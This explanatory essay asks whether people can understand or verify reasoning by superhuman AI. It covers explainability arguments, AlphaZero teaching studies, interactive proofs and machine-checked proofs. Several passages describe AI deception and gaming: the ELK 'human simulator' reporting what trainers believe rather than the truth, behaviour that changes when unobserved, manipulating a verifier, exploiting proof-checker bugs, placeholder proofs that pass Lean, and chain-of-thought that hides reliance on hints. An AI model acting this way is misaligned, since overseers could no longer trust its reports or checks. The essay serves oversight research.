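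Yampolskiy also gives a mathematical version, which treats explaining a decision as compressing a file without losing any information. There are 2^*N* possible files of *N* bits, but the number of shorter files, counting every length from zero up, is

$$2^0 + 2^1 + \dots + 2^{N-1} = 2^N - 1$$

No method can give every file its own shorter version, and fewer than one file in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. If an AI's decision corresponds to a file that can't be shortened, any shorter explanation must leave something out.

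The counting is correct, but most of those files are random noise, and a capable AI isn't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a neural network can handle new cases only to the extent that it has learned regularities in its training data, and regularities make compression possible. A pendulum's position at every moment, for example, follows from one equation and its starting conditions. The counting argument therefore gives no grounds for thinking that an AI's reasons won't shrink to a size people can manage, though they may still turn out to be too large. Yampolskiy adds that an AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but would then sometimes have to pass over the best one. People might well accept that, though it is a real drawback.

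Some of his other arguments are weaker. He predicts that nobody could grasp a concept that required an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ test ranks people by how they do in an hour or two, which is weak evidence of what they could learn in ten years from a good teacher. He also compares an AI's decisions to mathematical conjectures and its explanations to proofs, and cites Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system. But if no proof exists, the AI doesn't have one either, so this isn't a case of an AI understanding an explanation that people don't.

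In a later paper, *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between what someone has proved impossible from stated axioms and what someone sees no way to do. By that standard, his result about files is a proof, but his claim about people and superintelligence is still of the second kind.

### Understanding what nobody could memorise

Yampolskiy makes another argument from size by comparing minds directly. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more. A human mind therefore doesn't have a separate state to represent each state of the larger one, by the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some pigeons must share a hole). He concludes that humans could never fully understand such a mind.

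The pigeonhole argument shows that people can't hold a complete copy of a larger mind in their heads, but not that they can't understand how it works. A child can understand a mileage counter with so many digits that it has more possible readings than a brain has states. The last digit goes up by one each mile, and any digit that passes nine returns to zero and moves the digit on its left up by one. The child couldn't memorise all the readings, but doesn't need to. Physicists likewise understand the air in a bicycle pump through its pressure, volume and temperature, without following a single molecule.

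A physicist describing a tyre can ignore the individual molecules because no single one affects the tyre. With an AI, the details that an explanation leaves out may be important. A developer might have an excellent general account of how an AI chooses its actions and still miss a rule that applies only when nobody is watching. Yampolskiy has a point when he writes of "a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it". Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that people always interpret a neural network at some chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on their purpose. A rough account may be enough to monitor an AI, but guaranteeing that it is safe may require a very precise one.

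### What Charlesworth's theorem proves

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem that does give an exact result about comprehension. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) explains it for readers outside mathematical logic. The theorem concerns an agent A, which can be a person, a computer, or a team of both, and a program S that tries to tell whether other programs stop or run forever. This is the halting problem from Wentworth's dispute with Christiano. Roughly, if A can correctly deduce how and when S goes wrong, then A can also deduce that S lacks A's own ability to solve halting problems.

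An informal version of the proof uses a program called CheckMate, which consults S about whether CheckMate itself will stop and then does the opposite of what S answers. If S never answers, CheckMate keeps waiting and so runs forever. S therefore either gets CheckMate wrong or gives no answer. But A can prove what S does here, so A can work out whether CheckMate stops.

So no agent can have this kind of complete knowledge of a program that matches the agent's own ability at halting problems. Earlier arguments of this type, based on results by Gödel and Turing, applied only to reasoners that never make mistakes. Charlesworth's argument avoids that assumption by allowing S to be wrong nearly all the time and requiring A to be right only about S.

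However, the theorem sets an extremely high standard for knowing a program. For every possible program, A must be able to prove whether S gets it wrong. Suppose S is a single line of code that always answers "it stops". Anyone can understand that line, but to say exactly when its answer is wrong, A would have to solve the halting problem for every program, which no computer can do. By this standard, hardly anyone could understand even this one line. Charlesworth used the word "understand" in the 2006 statement of the theorem and dropped it in 2014 for clarity.

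To extend the theorem to understanding in general, he needs another premise, taken from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires, among other things, being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Together, the theorem and this premise imply that no agent can fully understand itself in a rigorous, deductive sense. This limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person, so it isn't specific to humans.

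A system that doesn't comprehend itself may still be able to explain a particular decision. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could not explain itself, but this doesn't follow. A woman can correctly explain that she took an umbrella because rain was forecast, even though she has no theory of how her brain works.

### Closed minds and universal explainers

A mind might also be unable to understand something for reasons unrelated to size. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey, for example, could not grasp the idea of an electron however much time it had. McGinn thought that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He argued that people could not discover this link between brain and experience through introspection,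 which doesn't show them their brains, or by observing brains, which doesn't show them experiences. The link would be natural, and a different kind of mind might find it obvious.

If McGinn is right, a superintelligence could have good reasons that no human could follow, however patiently it explained them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey doesn't even understand questions about electrons, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but people might understand a question but not its answer. A superintelligence may also rely on answers to questions that nobody has thought to ask.

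The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that humans are universal explainers, who can understand anything that any mind can explain. He bases this partly on an analogy with computers. A laptop can run any program a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human thought is universal in a similar way, so a superior mind could think faster and remember more, but could not have kinds of ideas that humans are unable to grasp. Yampolskiy comes close to agreeing. He compares people to weak classes of abstract machine that can't recognise some patterns that stronger classes can, but concedes that people would be in the same class as a superintelligence if they had infinite time.

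The analogy with computers doesn't fully support Deutsch's conclusion, because carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the conversation. Similarly, a clerk with a pencil could work through every step of an AI's computation and reach its answer without learning why the answer is right. Deutsch could reply that understanding is a kind of computation, so the clerk could carry out that computation too. But it isn't clear that doing so would give the clerk any understanding, since following the rules doesn't give Searle's man an understanding of Chinese.

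The clerk would also need far too much time. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word it produces. A clerk who did one per second, without sleep, would take more than 6,000 years per word. Nobody would need to do this if the AI's reasons had a short explanation, but people disagree about whether they do.

Letting people use notes is fair, since all of science relies on them. Notes don't remove the limit on how much people can keep in mind at once, which Yampolskiy puts at about seven items, but good concepts help by fitting more into each item. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon let chess players look at a board for five seconds and then rebuild the position from memory. A master could replace most of the pieces from a real game, and a beginner only a few. When the pieces were placed at random,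 the master did about as badly as the beginner. He had done better on real games because he remembered familiar groups of pieces as single items, not because he had a larger memory.

Unlimited time is a less reasonable assumption. A judge who has to approve or reject a plan this year can't use an explanation that takes three centuries to understand. Humanity has more time than the judge, and teaching improves, so teenagers now learn calculus that only a handful of people understood in 1680. Deutsch might therefore be right about what humans can eventually understand, but the judge would still have to decide without understanding the explanation.

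According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an AI may have many concepts that people lack but could learn from good explanations. It may also have alien concepts, which it relies on in its reasoning but which no human could grasp. They counter this possibility with a "principle of explanatory optimism". In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, given enough time, concise explanations and aids to memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a conjecture and offer no argument for it. They think that mechanistic interpretability, the project of explaining neural networks by their internal workings, can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true. They may well be right, but this isn't evidence for the principle.

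All of these views are hard to test. An explanation of consciousness that people could understand would refute McGinn's view of it, but a thousand years without one would not prove him right. Deutsch would be wrong if some good explanation were permanently beyond human understanding, but whenever people failed to understand one, he could say that they needed more time. Yampolskiy claims only that some decisions are beyond explanation, so explaining a million others would not refute him. A single important alien concept would refute the strong form of explanatory optimism. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, nobody has yet defined which intelligences the principle covers, so a defender could always reply that it doesn't cover the AI in question.

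Ted Chiang's short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table" (2000) describes how such a failure might look to the people experiencing it. Enhanced "metahumans" have taken over scientific research and share their results through a direct link between brains that ordinary humans can't use. Human scientists puzzle over poor translations and take metahuman devices apart to find the principles behind them. Suppose one of these scientists studies a device for thirty years and gets nowhere. The principle might be beyond any human, or a good teacher might be able to explain it in an afternoon, if any metahuman took the trouble. The scientist can't tell which, though if someone did teach her the principle, she would know that she could have understood it all along.

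### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Researchers have tried this kind of teaching with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Much of what it learned is familiar to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in its neural network.

Other parts of a chess network may be less familiar. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. They call these deeper representations alien, but the result shows only that familiar human concepts fit them badly. People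 might still be able to learn new concepts.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to people. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since those were likely to involve something that it had learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a direction *v* in the network's internal activity, using as few of its units as possible, such that

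$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every move } t$$

where *z*⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and *z*⁻ its activity along a rejected one. Such a direction represents something that the preferred line has more of throughout, and they treated it as a candidate concept. They also looked for concepts that the preferred line avoided, by reversing the inequality.

Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate concept could be taught, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. They chose a version that agreed with the finished system on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for those concepts about as well as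 patterns from AlphaZero's own games. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive both filters.

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

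| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so a few moves later White could safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally regard as a bad trade. If the pawn had not moved, White would have been losing. After studying AlphaZero's lines for this concept, the grandmaster improved from none out of four to two.

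Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and the results don't support a much stronger claim. All four players improved, but that would happen one time in sixteen if the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to get better or worse. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But with that mix of gains and losses, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is probably real but much less certain than the reported error suggests.

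The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned to look for stranger moves rather than any particular concept. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the improvement, though they note that players at this level already routinely look for surprising moves. They did run the comparison with the AI student, which learned faster from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones.

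The experiment is decent evidence that people can learn some of what only a superhuman system has discovered. It is much weaker evidence that no concept is beyond human understanding, because the filters kept the concepts that were easiest to teach. If AlphaZero has concepts that no human could grasp, they may well have been among the 97.6% that the filters removed, along with a great many useless ones. The students were also among the best chess players alive. If only people like them can learn a concept, everyone else, like Hardwig's layperson, has to take their word for it.

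It is also unclear how well the grandmasters understood what they had learned. They did more than memorise, since they could apply it to new positions, and one of them explained in detail what a quiet queen move achieved. But Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a given concept have in common, so the players may have learned a feel for the moves that nobody could put into words. This does little harm in chess, because AlphaZero's results show that its moves are good. If its moves had been subtly bad, the same lessons would have taught the grandmasters to play them too.

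## Can a claim be accepted without being understood?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had good reason to trust the moves before understanding them, because AlphaZero wins its games. Most claims have no such record, but a judge who can't follow the reasons for a claim may still be able to test it. Computer scientists can do this for some kinds of claim. In an interactive proof, the judge asks unpredictable questions that a liar would eventually answer incorrectly. In a formal proof, the speaker writes out every step so that a simple program can check the proof.

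### Two balls and a colour-blind friend

A woman tells her colour-blind friend that one of her two balls is red and the other green. They look identical to him, and he suspects that they are. He shows her one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or leaves them, depending on a coin toss she can't see. Then he shows her the balls again and asks whether he swapped them.

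If the colours differ, she answers correctly every time. If the balls are identical, nothing she sees depends on the coin, so she can only guess. Her chance of getting through *k* rounds by guessing is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and less than one in a million after twenty. This is the chance that a liar would get through, which differs from the chance that she is lying. If the friend was 99% sure at the start that the balls were identical, ten correct answers should leave him about 91% confident that they differ, and twenty should leave him 99.99% confident.

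By then he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red or what red looks like. He could have written the whole record of the game himself, since he knows when he swapped the balls. Computer scientists call such a proof "zero-knowledge" because the judge learns only that the claim is true. The friend is convinced because he tossed the coin himself, but a film of the game should not convince anyone else, since the two of them might have agreed on the swaps beforehand.

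He has to toss the coin because people who try to act randomly tend to alternate too often, and a clever liar could exploit that. The game proves slightly less than she claimed, because it shows only that she can tell the balls apart. She could do that with two red balls if one had a scratch he hadn't noticed.

In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier who can do only a modest amount of computing questions a prover of unlimited ability. True claims in NP have short, fixed proofs that can be checked without questions, but nobody knows of such a proof for a claim like "White can force a win from here". In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that by questioning a prover, a weak verifier can check any answer that a computer could find with a reasonable amount of memory, even if finding it took an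 astronomically long time. This covers forced wins in many board games of limited length. In principle, then, a strong enough AI could convince an amateur that a quiet pawn move wins without showing her why. In practice, the prover's calculations for a game like chess would be far too large for any real computer.

### When the verifier is a person

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) replace this theory's verifier, an error-free program, with a person who gets tired and makes mistakes. They ask when that person can safely accept a language model's claim without seeing inside the model or knowing how it reached its answer, which they call verifiability without transparency.

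The running example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. In each round she draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

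To work out how many are enough, let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim then gets through a round with probability at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1 - q)$$

The person multiplies these bounds together after each round and accepts the claim once the product falls to the level of risk she is willing to take. Zhang and colleagues prove that the risk of accepting a false claim stays below that level, even if the model has unlimited ability and adapts every answer to the conversation so far. However, a true claim must also survive every round, and it can fail whenever the model answers badly or the person makes a mistake.

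Suppose the colour-blind friend misremembers one time in ten whether he swapped the balls, and wants at most a one-in-a-thousand risk of being fooled. By this formula he needs 12 rounds instead of ten. Since he counts an honest answer as wrong whenever he misremembers, he will accept the truth only 28% of the time. If he misremembers only one time in a hundred, he needs 11 rounds and accepts the truth about 90% of the time. Careless judges can protect themselves from lies by asking more questions, but they will also reject many true claims.

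The guarantee holds only if the claim is either true or false and stays the same throughout. For each round that counts as evidence, the person must also know how likely the check is to expose a false claim, whatever the model replies. Questions that only ask for clarification don't count. She can follow up her own suspicions, as long as each round also has a fixed chance of being a random check.

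Even when she knows the chance that a random check will expose a false claim, that chance may be too small to help. Suppose the schedule breaks exactly one of its 200 requirements. A random draw finds the conflict one time in 200, so she would need 598 draws to bring the risk of missing it below 5%, while reading the whole list would take only 200 comparisons. Random checks save work only if a false claim fails a large share of them.

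Some claims have this property. To check that a table of numbers *C* is the product of two tables *A* and *B*, a judge can pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

If even one entry of *C* is wrong, *C* fails the test for at least half of the possible columns. With 1,000 rows and columns, multiplying the tables in the ordinary way takes about a billion multiplications, while each test takes at most about three million. Five tests cut the chance of missing an error to at most one in 32. Much of the work in designing interactive proofs is finding a way to restate a claim so that one error anywhere shows up almost everywhere, and nobody knows how to do this for a business plan.

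Zhang and colleagues use the same test to show that several small checks can be better than one large one. They compare multiplying the tables directly with putting the same effort into five random tests. In their example, the direct method has a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong product, above their 5% target, while the five tests have a 3.3% risk. But these figures depend on assumptions about mental strain, and halving the strain assumed for the direct method would let it meet the target too. Their simulations used a second language model as the verifier, so nobody has measured how people would do.

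The condition on human error may be the hardest to meet with a superintelligence, because it requires the person to carry out checks reliably whatever the model replies. A model that could flatter or confuse the organiser into misreading her own records would violate this condition, so the theorem protects her from false evidence but not from manipulation.

### What a proof checker replaces

A machine checks a formal proof, so persuasive writing can't affect the result. The best-known system is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). An author gives Lean some definitions, a statement and a proof. Lean breaks the proof into tiny steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, whether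 or not the author is honest, and whether the proof came from a professor or from an AI that made many failed attempts first.

Readers of an ordinary proof rely on its author and referees not to have missed anything, while readers of a formal proof rely on the kernel that checks it, a few axioms and the specification (the statement and the definitions it uses). The formal proof itself is a certificate that nobody has to read, even if it is millions of lines long.

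Computational Complexity contrasts two mathematicians who wanted this kind of check. Thomas Hales wanted to convince others of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Referees had spent years on the proof and would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself that a proof of his own was correct.

A superintelligence might find a bug in the kernel and write a false proof that exploits it. The usual defence is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) used three, one written in C++, one in Rust and one in Lean itself. To test whether the Rust checker would reject a bad proof, the audit also gave it a version that left out a necessary axiom, and the checker rejected it.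 Goldman's warning about followers who repeat a guru still applies, since kernels that implement the same rules could share a flaw in the rules. But a false proof would have to get past all of them at once, which is much harder than getting past a tired human referee.

### What people understood in late 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 major mathematical results by its AI. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) noted that some had Lean certificates, and that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for most of her career. She couldn't read the paper without an AI's help, and described its central construction as "some alien craziness". She also expected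 to learn a lot from it, so she evidently didn't think its ideas were beyond human understanding.

In the most extreme case, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a 17.4-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, said that he had "no understanding of the proof, and nobody does", but was more confident in it than in any other proof he had encountered (Novaknown, *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read*, 2026). Alpöge warned that his summary of Claude's parts might make no sense. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has since written an outline of the argument, so people have begun to understand its general structure.

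A proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was accepted first and understood within weeks. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed the conjecture as a way to settle whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster on random inputs. It concerns functions that behave like a dial responding only to small groups of switches. Roughly, if the dial's reading varies much at all, some single switch must have a noticeable effect. An ordinary computer can then imitate a quantum one by reading the influential switches first. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes how the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the conjecture on the third day of a run. The system later improved the result twice, and the proof checker Lean accepted the first and final versions.

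Aaronson (2026) said in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not understood the proof yet, but he believed it because of the Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it. Four of those experts, who had settled a special case in August, had already written an exposition for others to learn from. Aaronson was in the position of Hardwig's layperson, even on a conjecture named after him, except that he also had the Lean certificate.

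Operators are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on a kind of infinite-dimensional space called a Hilbert space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea then published a step-by-step explanation. Go Check Yourself points out that two preprints from 2023 claim to prove the opposite. A novice choosing between the preprints and Anthropic's proof would once have had to rely on Goldman's indirect signs alone. Now that three checkers have accepted one side's proof, the novice can pick the right side without knowing what an operator is.

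People have understood less of OpenAI's work on exotic four-dimensional spheres. An exotic sphere has a continuous correspondence with the ordinary sphere, but none that is smooth in both directions. Six papers by an internal model, which appeared in early December, argue that such spheres exist, which disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean checked that one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The checked theorem does not cover the further claim that there are infinitely many.

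The lead paper also reaches its conclusion by a different route from the Lean proof. It uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison had helped to invent as a research mathematician. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted, but joked that without a Lean proof of that route "maybe it is nonsense". Morrison then set up a public project to write one and invited readers to have their AIs work on it. Morrison was more willing to trust a machine-checked proof from somebody else's field than a readable paper built on Morrison's own ideas.

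On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same conjecture. It concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table by adding up products of its entries. The determinant, which subtracts some of those products, takes relatively few additions and multiplications to compute. Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot be computed so efficiently. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls proving this a "warmup" to proving that P and NP differ. Both proofs show that the number of operations needed must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size, though Anthropic's bound is somewhat stronger. Their agreement gives a novice who can read neither paper some reason to believe the conjecture, but that reason is weaker because the two companies' systems learned from much the same mathematics.

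### Is it the right theorem?

Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody has to check that the statement means what its readers think it means. Small surprises are common. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The equation *n* − 5 = 0 therefore has six solutions among them, 0 through 5, instead of the one most readers would expect.

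Omitting one word from the invariant subspace problem can reverse the answer. The problem asks for a *closed* subspace, one that contains every point its members get arbitrarily close to. Without that word, the answer is yes, and the proof is short. Applying the operator repeatedly to any nonzero point, then taking every combination of the points this produces, gives a subspace that the operator maps into itself. This subspace is always smaller than the whole space. A dishonest or careless author could formalise this easy version and claim to have solved the problem. Go Check Yourself therefore removed the condition from Anthropic's statement and confirmed that the proof then failed. It also confirmed that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians had already found counterexamples in a broader class of spaces in the 1980s.

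Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem their paper claimed. The Riemann proof is safer in this respect, because Lean's shared library held a reviewed definition of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, found that the main statement in the exotic spheres case was adapted from one in the same library.

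This kind of checking takes expertise, but much less than checking the proof would. Only definitions that the final statement depends on can change its meaning. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state once the library has defined the zeta function, so a mathematician can check those lines and ignore the other 17.4 million. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems divides the work this way, with careful review of new problems and automatic checking of solutions. For a famous conjecture, thousands of people know what the statement should be. A superintelligence might instead offer a theorem about objects it had defined itself, and those definitions could be as hard to judge as the proof.

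Readers can also misjudge what a correct theorem implies, and a proof checker would not catch that mistake. After the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, a well-known computer scientist told his followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speed-up, which he had never expected to exist, and has no effect on the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers.

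Proofs about machines have a further gap, because they concern a mathematical model of the machine. A programmer might prove that a program never changes a certain memory cell, assuming that a cell changes only when a program writes to it. But in 2014 researchers showed that on many ordinary memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells could make cells in adjacent rows leak enough charge to flip their bits, so the cell could change even though the proof was correct. A superintelligence that knew more physics than the people who wrote the model would be well placed to find or cause such gaps.

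Most advice has no formal statement. An AI could prove that a dosage schedule never raises a drug's level in the blood above some limit, given certain equations for how the body absorbs the drug. It could not prove in Lean that patients' bodies obey those equations, or that the drug will not harm their livers. A doctor could trust every step of the proof and still need trials to find out whether its premises were true. For advice such as whether to take a job or end a marriage, people wouldn't even agree on which theorem to prove.

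### The case for understanding anyway

The mathematician Park (2026) argues in *Automation Without Understanding* that the United States should pay to preserve mathematical understanding even though machines can now do mathematics. He compares this understanding to the chemistry that engineers at an automated water plant still need to know, because every complex system eventually fails in a way its designers did not foresee. He describes a proof as a product and understanding as a capacity that takes years of training to build.

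His main example is a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and nine mathematicians had to discuss and simplify the argument before others in the field could build on it. One team then tried to formalise the proof in Lean using an automated system. Lean's library lacked some of the necessary number theory, so the system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. A second team succeeded only by assuming the two deepest theorems without proof.

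The placeholder story is a good warning about specifications. But the missing number theory is a weaker reason to keep training mathematicians than it was in the summer, because by December an AI had produced a Lean proof about four-dimensional spaces, along with more than a thousand supporting files. Park also overstates his case when he writes that institutions can't stand behind a verdict no human understands. Sutherland is right to stand publicly behind the Riemann proof. Park's claim is more plausible for court verdicts. Nobody has written down exactly what would make a court's decision correct, so the judge's reasons are most of what anyone can examine.

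Understanding also has uses beyond deciding whether to believe a theorem. Someone who knows why one exotic sphere exists may be able to find others, or notice that the same method solves a problem in physics. An AI might do this work too, but people who understood nothing would have to rely on it to identify the questions worth asking.

Park recommends requiring AI systems that do consequential reasoning to state the claims a decision depends on in a form that machines can check. He concedes that a valid proof may still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. His proposal therefore needs people who can read a formal statement and notice that a condition is missing. So far, people have learned to do this by working through proofs for years. If machines take over the proofs, universities will need another way to teach this skill.

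## Can people tell whether an explanation gives the AI's real reasons?

A Lean proof is valid regardless of why the AI wrote it. Most advice comes without a proof, so it can matter whether the AI's explanation is faithful, meaning it gives the AI's real reasons. People often fail to give the real reasons even for their own choices.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a made-up reason without intending to deceive. A shopper who said that her pair was soft would have given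 a clear and true reason, but it couldn't have been why she chose that pair, since the other three were just as soft.

Nothing in her explanation would have revealed this. Nisbett and Wilson could tell only because they knew the pairs were identical and could compare many shoppers' choices.

### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could get an AI to tell them what it knows. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and people approve the actions if the predicted video ends with the diamond in place. But a thief could take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. If the AI predicted this video by working out what the thief would do, it would "know" that the diamond was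 gone, but people watching the video would not.

People could train an extra part of the AI, called a reporter, to read its internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The trainers would watch many videos, answer the question themselves, and reward the reporter for matching their answers. This training might produce a direct translator, which reports what the AI knows about the diamond, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead.

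| What happened | What the video shows | Trainer's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody took the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and left a photograph | A diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only when a photograph fools the trainers, and in those cases training rewards the simulator. If this happens in 10 of 1,000 training videos, the translator matches the trainers' answers on 990 videos and the simulator matches them on all 1,000. If the trainers somehow discarded every video that fooled them, both reporters would get perfect scores. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training would then give the AI no reason to tell people the truth rather than what they think is true.

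The trainers could also stage some thefts themselves, including the photograph, and reward the reporter for answering "no". This would eliminate a reporter that simulates someone who sees only the video, but not one that simulates the trainers, including what they know about the staged thefts. That reporter would still give the wrong answer about any trick that fooled the trainers.

Christiano and colleagues considered several other training methods and found difficulties with each. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so these difficulties don't rule out ordinary training producing a translator. But the trainers couldn't confirm that it had done so by asking only questions they could already answer.

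An AI's reasons are even harder to check than its reports about what is in a vault. Trainers can open some of the vaults to check those reports, but they can't see why an AI recommended a kidney drug, so they may end up rewarding whichever explanation doctors find convincing.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can partly get around this by planting a reason themselves, such as a hint. If the hint changes a model's answer, it must be part of the real explanation. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so researchers can check whether it mentions the hint. Experiments in 2023 found models following planted cues without mentioning them, but those models had no special training in reasoning at length.

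*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 downloadable reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then once with each of several hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to that answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

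| What the hint said | Influenced answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

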